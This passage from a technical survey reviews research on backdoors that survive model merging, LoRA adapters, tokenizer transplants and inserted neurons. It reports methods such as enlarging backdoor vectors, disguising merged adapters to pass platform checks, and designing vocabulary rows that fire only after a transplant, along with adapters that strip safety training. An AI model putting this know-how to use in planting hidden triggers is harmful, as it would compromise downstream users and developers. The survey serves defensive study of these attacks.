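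Neither the backdoor training nor the special patch is enough alone. With task arithmetic, backdoor training without the special patch fooled the classifier on 21.76% of images, since it starts from a deficit in the base model, as in the toy example. The patch without backdoor training reached 18.2%, which is more surprising because it reached 96.44% in a merge of just the five other contributors' models. The drop came from adding a clean CIFAR100 model, and the patch worked only 0.45% of the time when that model was used alone. Ordinary training on the task had made the model resistant, and backdoor training keeps that resistance from developing. In the toy example, the margin starts at +1 but clean fine-tuning subtracts from it, so it may be $1 - 5c$ rather than $1 + 10c$.

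The 18.2% is also the right baseline for judging the attack, because it comes from the same trigger in a merge with nothing planted. The planted weights account for about 80 percentage points of BadMerging's success with task arithmetic. With TIES, the trigger alone reached 52.27%, so the planted weights account for fewer than 50 points.

#### Attacks on somebody else's task

The attacker can also target a label from another contributor's task. Every contributor uses the same text encoder, so the supplier of a CIFAR100 model can aim at the text features of "stop sign" without having a traffic-sign dataset. In these tests, the attacker had a few pictures of the target and did not know the task's other labels. The patch was slightly larger, at 1.5% of the image.

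With task arithmetic, the merged model classified 99.06% of the triggered traffic signs as stop signs. The lowest rate among the five merging methods was 92.88%. The backdoor came from the model for everyday objects, so a developer who vetted only the traffic-sign model would have missed it. When the target was one model of car, the Acura RL, success ranged from 89.21% to 96.28%, perhaps because many cars have similar names and looks. A BadNets backdoor aimed at the same car reached 1.41%.

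#### How many models, and which

As the number of merged tasks rose from two to eight, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 92.52% on the attacker's own task and from 97.22% to 93.78% on another contributor's task. The likely cause is interference, in which the other models' small effects on the triggered images add up. The merging coefficient stayed at 0.3 throughout, so it cannot explain the drop.

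Merges of models for the same task are a harder test for a backdoor, and the evidence on them conflicts. Developers make these merges, often by plain averaging, to get a more accurate model. Zhang and colleagues report that BadMerging's success rate stayed above 90% in such merges. When Pawlak and colleagues merged one BadMerging model with nine clean ones, each with a coefficient of 0.1, the attack's success rate averaged 27% on CIFAR100 and 84% on ImageNet100, another image collection. The choice of target may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Pawlak and colleagues averaged over five targets, which for CIFAR100 were beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale, while the standard CIFAR100 target in the BadMerging experiments was "aquarium fish". Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points on CIFAR100.

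### Backdoor vectors

Pawlak and colleagues separated the planted part of a model from the rest. They fine-tuned two models on the same task, one with the backdoor and one without, and subtracted:

$$\mathrm{BV} = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}} .$$

A backdoor vector is the difference between the weights of a poisoned model and those of a model trained the same way on clean data. The poisoned model's task vector is therefore the clean model's task vector plus the backdoor vector, and averaging it with other models' task vectors shrinks both parts by the same factor. Someone who has only the poisoned model can't compute the backdoor vector because they don't have the clean model's weights to subtract.

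Once the two parts are separated, the backdoor's strength can be adjusted on its own. When the team added a backdoor vector to a clean CLIP model at increasing strength, accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed while attack success rose steeply. This matches the toy example's straight line with a threshold fairly well.

Adding the vector of one backdoor to a model that already contains another can raise the success rate of the existing backdoor. This transfer was strong between backdoors that differed only in patch position or in the random seed used to make them, and weaker between those with different target labels or datasets. It also depended on direction. A BadNets vector strengthened a BadMerging backdoor but not the other way round, and the vector for a small patch helped a larger patch more than the reverse. Two poisoned models in one merge could therefore reinforce each other even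 if their makers did not coordinate. Subtracting a backdoor vector lowers the success rate, which suggests a defence.

The paper's main distinction is between inherent triggers, which the attacker computes to exploit a weakness of the base model, and injected triggers, such as a plain white square, which have no effect until someone trains a model to respond to them. Inherent triggers still worked in merges made entirely of clean models, but injected ones did not. Adding more clean models weakened an inherent trigger when they all covered the attacked task, but not when they covered different tasks, presumably because none of those models had learned to resist it. Inherent triggers survive best because much of what they depend on lies in the base model, which all the merged models share. Averaging leaves that base at full strength and dilutes only what the attacker added.

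For some tasks, an attacker could find a trigger that works on the merged model without having contributed anything to it. A developer who inspected each contributed model would find no backdoor, because the fault would lie in the public base model.

Injected triggers can also survive if the attacker makes the planted change strong enough. Pawlak and colleagues combined several backdoor vectors, keeping only the weights that all of them changed in the same direction. They added the vectors rather than averaging them, so the result was larger as well as cleaner. In a merge with five clean models for the same task, this raised the success rate of a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR100 from 0.25% to 100% and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. With nine clean models, the backdoor reached only 12%. The same method raised BadMerging from 27% to 97% in the nine-model test. Averaging the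 vectors barely helped, and keeping the same number of randomly chosen weights reached only 36%.

These experiments all used image classifiers built on CLIP. The paper also warns that treating backdoors as vectors assumes that the effects of task vectors add up, and whether they do depends on the model's size and the amount of pretraining.

### Attackers who train only an adapter

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute, so many attackers would use LoRA instead. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoBAM*, found that LoRA makes BadMerging much less effective. On the largest CLIP model, in merges of six models, the attack succeeded 98.56% of the time with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, it succeeded 46.78% of the time at rank 4, 57.33% at rank 8 and 58.62% at rank 16. The success rate of attacks on another contributor's task fell further, from 98.27% to between 30% and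 42%.

The cause seems to be the size of the change. Full fine-tuning moved the poisoned weights a straight-line distance of 129 from the base weights, while LoRA at rank 8 moved them 5. Merging then scaled the small LoRA change down further.

The team's remedy for the attacker is to enlarge the planted change before uploading it. The attacker trains one clean and one poisoned model with LoRA, and uploads

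$$\theta_{\text{upload}} = \theta_{\text{clean}} + k\,(\theta_{\text{poisoned}} - \theta_{\text{clean}})$$

with $k$ greater than 1. The part in brackets is a backdoor vector, though nobody had given it that name yet. With plain averaging, task arithmetic and TIES, success rose to between 95% and 100%. AdaMerging was more resistant, at 71% to 90%, although the attack did as well there as elsewhere once the clean contributors also used LoRA.

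When Yin and colleagues tripled all of the poisoned model's weights, including those it inherited from the base, the attack's success rate fell from 57.33% to 0.04%. A change this large takes the network far outside the range in which its behaviour is even roughly linear.

A suspicious developer might measure how far each model's weights have moved from the base model's. At a moderate $k$, the poisoned model's weights had moved 57 units, slightly less than the 62 of a typical clean model, so the check would miss it. At $k = 15$, they had moved 158 units, and the model would stand out. But the clean models in that comparison were made by fine-tuning all the weights. Other adapters probably move the weights by only a few units, so even the moderate version might stand out among them.

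### Language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time instead of choosing from a list of labels, so results from CLIP may not apply. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the standard test, they merged three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, one for judging whether two sentences mean the same, one for judging whether a sentence answers a question, and one for spotting hate speech. The attacker supplied the model for comparing sentences. The trigger, the rare word "MG", was meant to make the merged model answer "merging" on all three tasks.

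The table shows the results for sentence comparison with task arithmetic. The last two columns give accuracy on clean examples.

| Attack | Success before merging | Success after merging | Uploaded model's accuracy | Merged model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80.8% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 100% | 0% | 77.2% | 68.2% |
| BadMerging | 0% | 0% | 54.6% | 67.0% |
| LoBAM, $k = 2$ | 100% | 0.4% | 6.0% | 54.6% |
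| LoBAM, $k = 3.5$ | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50.6% |
| Merge Hijacking | 100% | 100% | 80.8% | 74.4% |

Merging diluted BadNets even more here than in CLIP, cutting its success rate from 100% to zero. BadMerging never worked, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to its training method not suiting models that generate text. This is weak evidence about what the idea behind BadMerging could do in a language model, because a rival team adapted it from an attack on images. LoBAM survived merging when the enlargement was big enough, but the model then got every clean example of its own task wrong, so nobody would have merged it.

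Merge Hijacking also relies on enlargement. The attacker first trains a backdoor on a mixture of unrelated tasks, so that it does not depend on any one of them, and isolates its backdoor vector. They then discard part of the vector, preferentially keeping the largest changes, enlarge what remains and add it to the base model. Before release, they repair the damage by fine-tuning the model on the task they mean to advertise, with the trigger still in the data, so that it scores as well on that task as a clean model. Across four merging methods on Llama 3 8B, attack success rates ranged from 91.8% to 100%.

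More enlargement can make the backdoor more reliable but reduce the model's accuracy. Without enlargement, the merged model responded to the trigger on 0% of the sentence comparisons. This rose to 55.6% at a factor of 1.5 and 99.6% at 1.8. At a factor of 3 the backdoor still worked every time, but accuracy on the question-answering task had dropped from 84.6% to 69.8%. The sentence-comparison result looks like dilution with a threshold, but the toy example doesn't explain why the backdoor worked every time on the other two tasks even without enlargement.

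The attack's success rate stayed at 100% as the number of merged models rose from two to six. The attack was still highly effective when the poisoned model's share was 0.2, but failed at lower shares. It also worked in merges with publicly released models, including one that NVIDIA fine-tuned for mathematics. The success rate was still 100% after fine-tuning the merged model on 100 clean examples per task and then pruning a fifth of its weights.

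The trigger in these tests exploited no known weakness of the base model, so a language-model backdoor can survive merging just by being strong enough. Success still varied with the kind of trigger, from 100% with a rare word to about 87% with a whole sentence, 78% with a grammatical pattern and around 55% with unusual characters. The planted behaviour was also crude, since anyone who saw a model answer "merging" to a question about hate speech would notice the problem. When the attacker instead planted wrong but plausible answers, the success rate before any defence was about 96%.

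### What ownership fingerprints add

Developers who want to protect their models have run much the same experiment. The owner trains a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, so that they can later prove somebody copied it. This fingerprint differs from a backdoor only in its purpose, and the owner wants to know whether a thief could remove it by merging. These tests use language models and come mostly from researchers with no stake in the attacks above.

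Cong, He and colleagues (2024), in *Have You Merged My Model?*, put an existing fingerprint, Instructional Fingerprint, into the chat version of Llama 2 7B and merged it with WizardMath, a mathematics model built on the same base. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DNF*, tested a fingerprint triggered by a writing style, such as Shakespearean prose, combined with particular word choices. The table shows how often, in per cent, the secret prompts still produced the secret response as the fingerprinted model's share of each two-model merge varied.

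| Fingerprinted model | Method | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (Cong and colleagues) | Task arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 | 75 | 100 |
| | TIES | 50 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B (Xu and colleagues) | Task arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 97 | 99 |
| | TIES | 4 | 22 | 59 | 94 | 99 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B (Xu and colleagues) | Task arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 87 | 100 |
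| | TIES | 8 | 62 | 78 | 90 | 97 | 98 |
| Falcon3 7B (Xu and colleagues) | Task arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 18 | 77 | 95 | 98 |
| | TIES | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With task arithmetic, all four fingerprints show the pattern that dilution predicts. They work almost perfectly at a share of 0.6 and hardly at all at 0.2, and most of the change happens between 0.3 and 0.5. (Cong and colleagues used only eight secret prompts, so their figures move in steps of 12.5 points.)

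TIES preserved the fingerprints much better, probably because it averages only the changes that agree with the majority direction. When the fingerprinted model made a large change to a weight and the other model made none, that change therefore keeps its full size. But in the six-model CLIP merges, BadNets did slightly worse with TIES than with task arithmetic. In those merges, the software also multiplied the combined change by 0.3.

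The type of trigger mattered, as it did with fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues found that with task arithmetic, HashChain, a fingerprint whose prompts are ordinary questions, had largely vanished at a share of 0.5, while fingerprints with rare tokens lasted longer. They suggest that rare tokens are less entangled with the model's general behaviour.

Even for one kind of fingerprint, the results depend heavily on the set-up. *MergePrint* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2024) also tested Instructional Fingerprint on Llama 2 7B models, but put the fingerprint into WizardMath and merged that with the chat model. In an even merge with task arithmetic, the secret response appeared less than 10% of the time, whereas Cong and colleagues had found 75%. A developer can't rely on any particular coefficient as the point below which backdoors stop working.

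Yamabe and colleagues then built a fingerprint specifically to survive merging. They could not know what a thief would merge their model with, so they used the base model as a stand-in. During training, they repeatedly mixed the two, keeping only a tenth of their model's difference from the base, and adjusted the weights until the mixture gave the secret response. They also searched for a prompt that already made that response more likely, but stopped before the base model would give it. The finished fingerprint did not fire in any of seven other models, so its prompt, unlike BadMerging's patch, did not work without the planted weights.

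The fingerprint still survived. In a three-model merge where the fingerprinted model had a share of 0.1, the secret response appeared 93% of the time with task arithmetic and every time with TIES. Two different fingerprints could also coexist in one merge. When the team merged the fingerprinted model in equal parts with up to six others, the fingerprint survived in every case except a TIES merge that added Swallow-7B, a model trained extensively on Japanese.

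This is the least reassuring of the fingerprint results for a developer worried about backdoors. Lowering an untrusted model's coefficient also weakens whatever made the model worth including, and at a share of 0.1 little of that may remain. The prompt was 174 characters of near-gibberish, and the response appeared reliably only when almost all of the characters were correct, so ordinary use of the merged model would not have revealed it.

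## Adapters, vocabulary entries and neurons moved into another model

Merging combines complete sets of weights, but developers also move much smaller parts, such as an adapter, a vocabulary entry or a few neurons. Such a part may be too small to carry a backdoor. To carry one by itself, the part must both recognise the trigger and produce the response. The receiving model's activations must also represent roughly the same things as the activations the part was trained to work with.

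The Swedish traffic-sign network that Gu and colleagues built from a backdoored US one kept the sticker detectors but not the layers that acted on them, so most of the wrong answers disappeared. A sticker detector copied into an unrelated network would probably have even less effect, because its incoming weights would multiply inputs that represent something else.

### One backdoor adapter, many useful ones

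An adapter can easily carry a hidden behaviour into another model. It changes weights in many layers, which leaves room both to recognise the trigger and to produce the response, and the recipient normally attaches it to the same base model it was trained on. A single adapter is enough, although a more elaborate attack splits the behaviour between adapters that are each harmless on their own.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) note in *LoRATK* that few people would download a stranger's language model when a well-tested one from Meta or Alibaba is available. But people do try strangers' adapters, because the files are small and are advertised as adding a particular skill. An attacker can train one adapter on the backdoor alone, merge it with useful adapters that other people have published, and upload the results as improved versions. Merging needs no further training, so the attacker can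 reuse one backdoor adapter for any number of skills.

Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which brings in information from elsewhere in the text, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each position separately. An adapter can change the weight matrices of either block or both. The team took an adapter that made Llama 3.1 8B give hostile answers and deleted parts of it. Deleting the feed-forward part cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero, while deleting other parts left it at 100%.

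They therefore trained a backdoor adapter that changed only the feed-forward matrices, and compared it with backdoor adapters that each changed the same matrices as the task adapter it was combined with. The table gives task scores and attack success rates in per cent, averaged over several kinds of task adapter and over backdoors that made the model ignore its safety training, answer negatively or refuse to answer. The two base models had different trigger set-ups, so their rows are not directly comparable.

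| Base model | Task | Score, clean adapter | Score, same matrices | Attack success | Score, feed-forward only | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Commonsense questions | 87.5 | 85.9 | 55.3 | 84.8 | 95.8 |
| | Medical exam questions | 65.0 | 60.2 | 84.8 | 62.7 | 98.0 |
| | Short programs | 43.7 | 18.6 | 96.4 | 34.9 | 99.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Commonsense questions | 86.2 | 75.2 | 68.7 | 84.4 | 83.0 |
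| | Medical exam questions | 60.0 | 21.6 | 98.7 | 53.3 | 98.7 |
| | Short programs | 34.3 | 3.0 | 96.3 | 19.7 | 98.5 |

The loss of useful skill varies a lot. On commonsense questions, Llama's drop is under three points, and nearly all of it comes from one uncommon type of task adapter, which scored 75.9. The other four types stayed at about 87. Programming scores fell much more, by 9 points from 44 on Llama and by 15 points from 34 on Mistral. The attack relies on people wanting the adapter, so it is less convincing for programming. Anyone who compared the re-uploaded adapter with the original would see the drop, though most users probably only check that it beats the base model.

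An attacker could instead take a published adapter and train it further on backdoor data. On Llama, this gave an attack success rate of almost 100% but cut the commonsense score to 41.3, below the 70.4 that the model scored with no adapter. Merging did less damage than further training and took less work.

It isn't obvious why the feed-forward version survives merging so well, and lack of overlap with the task adapter can't be the whole explanation. Many task adapters change only attention matrices, so the two sets of changes can't interfere directly. But the feed-forward version also reached 95% when the task adapter changed every type of matrix, compared with 61.5% for a backdoor adapter that also changed every type.

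Varying the planted response also affects how often a backdoor works after merging. A backdoor adapter with matching matrices worked 0.6% of the time after merging when every poisoned example had the same insult as its answer, but 27.6% of the time when the insults were reworded in many ways. Liu, Zhong and colleagues suspect that training on one constant answer is too unlike ordinary language-model training to combine well with other changes. They also caution that their results may not hold for backdoors they did not test.

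When the feed-forward version is merged with one of the common adapters that change two attention matrices, the resulting file changes a combination of matrices that hardly any legitimate adapter does, so a platform could reject it for that alone. To avoid this, the team filled in the missing matrices so that the merged file looked like the most popular type of adapter. On commonsense questions, the attack success rate was again 95.8% with Llama, but only 72.6% with Mistral. With Qwen2.5 14B, the disguised version averaged more than 96% on both medical questions and programs.

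Adapters for text-to-image models can carry backdoors as well. *When LoRA Betrays* describes an attack in which the attacker trains an adapter on a few pairs of trigger word and target image. With the adapter installed, the model produces the target image 99.8% of the time when the prompt contains the trigger word.

### What the trigger becomes inside the adapter

An attacker chooses the trigger in the training data, but the adapter may respond to a broader range of inputs. In Lelle's prompt-injection experiments, the poisoned examples all began "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", phrased like a citation of one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Lelle then tried dozens of other openings on the trained adapters.

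For an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, other RFC citations worked as triggers 96% of the time, or 90% without a section number. Citations of other technical standards with the same structure worked only 17% of the time, so the adapter was responding mainly to "RFC".

Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same kind of data, learned to respond to "per" instead. The backdoor took hold properly in two of three adapters. In those two, openings that began with a lower-case "per" triggered it 96% and 89% of the time, compared with 10% and 6% for other openings. "Perfunctory" also triggered it in most cases, while "PER" in capitals rarely did. Someone who began a message with "per our agreement" could plausibly trigger it by accident.

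So the base model helps determine what the trigger is, even with the same poisoned data. The trigger's wording also matters. A longer trigger, made mostly of common English words and claiming authorisation from an administrator, worked 79% of the time on average in the Qwen model and did not transfer to any other category of opening. This unpredictability complicates the scanners that Lelle later built.

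A backdoor can be weaker in a smaller adapter. With 25 poisoned examples, adapters of rank 8 had an average attack success rate of 52.8%, while those of rank 16 and 32 reached 100%. Clean accuracy was about the same at every rank, so measuring it would not reveal the difference. The attack was easier on a larger base model. Fifteen poisoned examples produced an attack success rate of 31% on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 96% on the 7-billion-parameter one.

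To find which layers the backdoor depended on, Lelle ran a poisoned and a clean adapter on the same 30 texts containing the trigger. While the poisoned model ran, Lelle replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with those from the clean model. If the backdoor depends on those outputs, replacing them should stop it. Without any replacement, the attack succeeded on 73.3% of the texts. Replacing the outputs of the matrix that ends each feed-forward block, in layers 18 to 21 of 28, cut this to 3.3%. Replacing the outputs of an attention matrix never brought it below 46.7%, whichever layers Lelle chose.

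That experiment used only one poisoned adapter, but its result agrees with the deletion test in LoRATK. The results are less clear in an earlier version of the LoRATK work, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). On Llama 2 7B, one backdoor made the model mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI, and deleting the adapter's feed-forward part cut the backdoor's success rate from 92.5% to 35%. A second backdoor made answers about Joe Biden negative, lowering their average positivity from 76 to 32 out of 100. Deleting the feed-forward part raised it to 69, but deleting one of the attention parts instead raised it almost as much, to 63. Feed-forward blocks seem to be the usual place for a backdoor in an adapter, though they need not hold all of it.

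### How a vocabulary entry changes meaning

A vocabulary entry is far smaller than an adapter. It is one row of numbers, or two in models that use separate rows for reading and writing a token, which is too small to contain a recogniser. Liu, Yu and colleagues nevertheless built entries, which they call breaker tokens, that do nothing in the donor but take over the output of the model that receives them.

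The attack exploits the way a tokenizer transplant reuses coefficients. By default, mergekit first picks a small set of shared tokens, 64 in these experiments, one at a time. It starts with the token whose donor row is most closely aligned with the donor's row for the new token, subtracts the part that this token accounts for, and repeats the search on the remainder. It then finds the coefficients that best rebuild the donor's new row from this set and applies them to the base model's rows for the same tokens.

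The last step assumes that the shared tokens are arranged in much the same way in both models. Some invented numbers in two dimensions show what can happen when they are not. Suppose the donor's rows for "harbour" and "port" are almost identical, at (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.2), while the base model's rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An attacker adds a token to the donor that equals "harbour" minus "port", so its coefficients are 1 and −1. The transplant turns this into

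$$\text{donor: } (1,0)-(0.98,0.2)=(0.02,-0.2), \qquad \text{base: } (1,0)-(0,1)=(1,-1).$$

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the token's row with the final internal vector the network computes from the text so far. If that vector is typically (10, 0) in the donor, the new token scores 0.2 against 10 for "harbour" and almost never appears. If the typical vector in the base model is (7, −3), the new token scores 10 against 7 for "harbour" and appears very often.

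In a real model the rows have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which gives an attacker many more combinations to choose from. The attacker can calculate a suitable one from the public weights of both models without training either, but must know which base model to target. The planted token can stand for any text, such as an insult or a hidden tag. The transplant itself activates the backdoor. Afterwards, the base model's ordinary internal vectors are enough to produce the token, with no trigger phrase in the prompt.

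#### How often the planted token appears

The team tested 65 donor-base pairs, using models of up to 14 billion parameters. They measured the emission rate (the share of answers containing the planted token) on general instructions, reading-comprehension questions and school mathematics problems.

Twenty of the pairs came from matching each of five small models with every other, in both directions. In ten of them, the emission rate reached at least 50% on one of the three sets of prompts while staying at or below 5% in the donor. The attack failed in a few pairs. A token moved from Qwen2 0.5B to Qwen3 0.6B never appeared, and one moved the other way appeared in at most 1.6% of answers. The attack can still work between closely related models, whose vocabularies are arranged alike. It reached 100% from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 3B. Among the larger tests, 23 pairs with a small base model and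 a large donor had a median rate of 93%. Six pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 54%.

These rates come from the set of prompts on which each attack did best, so they overstate what a typical user would see. In some pairs, the transplant damaged the base model so badly, even without a planted token, that nobody would have deployed it. Six pairs are more worrying because a clean transplant left the base model nearly as good as before. In those pairs, the planted token appeared in 91% to 100% of the base model's answers and in no more than 5% of the donor's.

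Models with high emission rates can differ greatly in how readable their answers are. In one pair, the model's answers contained only the planted token. In another, the token appeared in 66% of answers but made up only 9.4% of the text, which was otherwise readable. A row of random numbers added in the same way never appeared in the base model's answers, so the effect comes from the attacker's design, not simply from adding a token.

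An attacker can use one donor against many base models. The team used Gemma 2 2B as the donor for 13 base models from five families. They left its original weights unchanged and designed a separate row for each base model. The average emission rate was above 99% in eight of the 13 base models and above 68% in ten. In the donor, it never exceeded 3% on any set of prompts. In another test, the team put five rows into one donor, each designed for a different base model. All five base models then produced planted tokens in every answer on at least one set of prompts, and the donor produced none.

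The result also holds for methods other than mergekit's default. Against three other methods that reuse coefficients, the best average emission rates were 94%, 79% and 71%, though many attempts had much lower rates.

#### Merging and fine-tuning afterwards

Liu, Yu and colleagues merged two affected models with clean relatives in three ways, including plain averaging and TIES, and the planted token's emission rate stayed at 99.9% or 100%. Merging dilutes an ordinary backdoor, but the clean model has no row for the planted token, so the software has nothing to average that row with and copies it unchanged. Merging does change the rest of the network, so the copied row could in principle have stopped matching the network's internal vectors, but it did not in these two cases.

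Fine-tuning had more effect. The team trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on two affected models, each adapter on 5,000 examples of general instructions, programming or mathematics. Before fine-tuning, both models produced the token in at least 98% of their answers on the main prompt sets. The table shows the rates after fine-tuning, in per cent, on four kinds of prompt.

| Base model | Fine-tuned on | Instructions | Mathematics | Trivia | Wikipedia text |
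|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | Instructions | 3 | 70 | 44 | 99 |
| | Programming | 6 | 55 | 68 | 96 |
| | Mathematics | 64 | 0 | 85 | 96 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Instructions | 3 | 3 | 8 | 87 |
| | Programming | 3 | 1 | 20 | 91 |
| | Mathematics | 80 | 1 | 87 | 94 |

Each model mostly stopped producing the token on prompts like those it had been fine-tuned on. A developer who fine-tunes a model for mathematics and then tests it only on mathematics would conclude that the problem was gone. Fine-tuning on general instructions suppressed the token much better in Qwen3 than in Qwen2, so the paper's summary, that suppression is mainly confined to prompts resembling the training data, is somewhat too pessimistic for Qwen3. Both models still produced the token when asked to continue a passage from Wikipedia.

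The adapters changed only attention and feed-forward matrices, so the planted row stayed unchanged. Training could only steer the network's internal vectors away from that row, and apparently did so only for the kinds of text in the training data. Higher adapter ranks helped but did not solve the problem. At rank 64, the Qwen2 model trained on instructions produced the token in 23% of mathematics answers, down from 70%, but still in 88% of Wikipedia continuations.

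Both models in the fine-tuning test had suffered serious damage, however. Qwen2 correctly predicted a passage's last word 41% of the time after a clean transplant, but only 2% of the time after the attack. Its scores on two common multiple-choice tests hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those would have missed the damage. The subtler cases, where the model still works well, may respond differently to fine-tuning.

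The planted row enters the base model because the software adds every token that the donor has and the base lacks. Someone who wants Finnish words could transplant only a chosen list of them.

### Neurons added to a network

A neuron can detect a trigger through its incoming weights and push the network towards a response through its outgoing weights, whereas a vocabulary entry has room for neither function. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *PoTrojan*, demonstrated this with a toy network that converts four binary digits into a number from 0 to 15. They added one neuron with an incoming weight of 1 from each digit and set it to fire only when the sum was exactly 4, which happens only for the input 1111. The neuron's outgoing weight of −1 lowered the network's answer for 1111 from 14.922 to 13.922, which rounds to 14 instead of 15. The other fifteen answers did not change.

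For a real image classifier, the attacker picks a picture as the trigger and records the outputs $a_i$ of the neurons in the layer before the inserted one. The new neuron then fires only when

$$\sum_i w_i A_i = \sum_i w_i a_i ,$$

where $A_i$ are the same neurons' outputs for whatever picture the network is looking at and $w_i$ are the new neuron's incoming weights. Other pictures will almost never give exactly the same sum. The team also inserted such neurons into AlexNet and VGG16, two well-known image classifiers, without altering any existing weight, so ordinary accuracy could not suffer.

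Because the neuron fires only at one exact value, it is hard to find and works only in its original network. The number on the right depends on every weight in the earlier layers. If a developer retrained those layers even slightly, or moved the neuron into another network, the chosen picture would give a different sum and the neuron would not fire. A neuron that fires over a range of values would tolerate more change but would fire by accident more often.

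Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *LoneNeuron*, added a single neuron right after the first layer of an image classifier. The neuron responds to a faint pattern that people cannot see. The attack success rate was 100% across eight networks and five datasets, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. The first layer often stays frozen during fine-tuning, which protects the neuron. But the neuron only detects the pattern. The attacker also retrains the rest of the network to react when the neuron fires, so copying the neuron alone into a clean classifier would not transfer the backdoor.

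The extra neuron also requires seven additional lines in the model's code. As with other backdoors in the architecture, loading the weights into a trusted copy of the code removes it. Many developers would not otherwise notice the change. In the team's survey, 21.8% of practitioners and 44.6% of machine-learning researchers said they would read a third-party model's source code.

An attacker can build a backdoor from neurons already in the model, without changing its code. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) directly edited the weights of trained image classifiers to build a path from the trigger to the attacker's label, without using poisoned training data. Their attacks succeeded more than 96% of the time on four datasets and four kinds of network. A modest number of existing neurons can evidently hold a whole backdoor if someone fits them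 to that particular network.

### Neurons moved from one trained network to another

In all three attacks, the attacker builds a backdoor inside a known host model. None involves moving neurons from one trained network into another, as a developer would when unknowingly reusing part of a backdoored model. The attacks' implications for that case depend mainly on whether the two networks share a base model.

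Networks trained separately have no common order of neurons. Let $W_1$ be the incoming weights of a layer, $W_2$ its outgoing weights, and $\sigma$ the function that each neuron applies to its total input. Shuffling the neurons with a permutation matrix $P$ gives a network with different weight matrices and identical behaviour:

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x) = (W_2 P^{\top})\,\sigma(P W_1 x).$$

Neuron 17 might respond to yellow patches in one classifier and to vertical edges in the other. A transplanted sticker detector that relies on neuron 17 to detect yellow would receive a signal about edges instead, and its output would go to neurons unrelated to speed limits. Separately trained networks may also learn different features, in which case no reordering of neurons would make them match. The success of inserted neurons is weak evidence about this situation, because their makers had calculated or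 trained the connections for the host.

When two models are fine-tuned from the same base, each neuron normally keeps its place and much the same role. Copying a neuron's weights from one to the other is equivalent to merging the models with a coefficient of 1 for those weights and 0 for all the others. This does not dilute the copied weights, so a backdoor that lies entirely within them should survive. A backdoor spread over many layers would lose whatever the developer did not copy. Experiments by Pawlak and colleagues give some support to this, since a well-chosen subset of the planted changes was enough for a strong backdoor in CLIP, while a random subset of the same size worked much less well. However, the researchers selected weights from across the network, not complete neurons.

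Whole blocks of early layers are easier to move because the developer trains new layers on top of them, which builds the missing connections. Yao and colleagues' latent backdoors reached an attack success rate of up to 100% in image classifiers this way.

For language models with different origins, a learned translation can replace a shared base. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) trained a mapping from the internal vectors of one model to those of another, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They then translated a vector that switches off a backdoor in one model and used it to change the behaviour of the other. Something about how a model represents a backdoor can therefore carry over to a model with different weights. But a backdoor can only be removed from a model that already has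 one, so the experiment gives no evidence that a clean model would acquire a backdoor this way. A developer who moved neurons without such a mapping would also lack the translation that this transfer relied on.

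## Behaviours that appear only when parts are combined

In the tokenizer transplants that Liu, Yu and colleagues tested, the planted vocabulary entry had almost no effect in the donor model. The harmful output appeared only after the entry was transplanted into the base model. An attacker can also prepare adapters and whole models that show harmful behaviour only when combined.

To define this case exactly, let $S_i$ be the attack success rate of parent $i$, measured with the real trigger, and let $S_M$ be the rate for the merged model. Let $b_i$ and $b_M$ be the rates that the same trigger reaches in clean versions of those models. Composition has created the behaviour if

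$$S_i \approx b_i \ \text{ for every parent } i, \qquad \text{but} \qquad S_M \gg b_M .$$

A dormant backdoor also looks harmless in ordinary testing, but one parent already contains it, and anyone who knows the trigger can activate it there. For example, the poisoned model that Zhang and colleagues used in their merges responded to the trigger before merging. When combining the models creates the behaviour, even the attacker can't trigger it in any of the parents.

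The merged model needs its own baseline because merging makes some triggers, such as the patch in BadMerging, more effective even when nobody has planted a backdoor.

### A threshold that neither part reaches

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sign classifier classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign once the evidence for "speed limit" reaches 1.0. Two adapters each add 0.6 when a yellow sticker is in the picture. With either adapter alone, the evidence is 0.6 and the classifier outputs "stop". With both attached at full strength, the evidence is 1.2 and it outputs "speed limit". A tester who ran each adapter separately on ten thousand stop signs with the sticker would see only correct outputs.

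A tester who looked at the scores instead of the labels might still notice that the sticker has an odd effect, but not if the adapters do different jobs. If one adapter makes a neuron respond to the sticker with strength $a$, and the other connects that neuron to the label "speed limit" with strength $b$, the sticker raises the score for "speed limit" by $a \times b$. The first adapter alone has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the second alone has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so in both cases the increase is zero. When the adapters are combined, $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and the score rises by 1.

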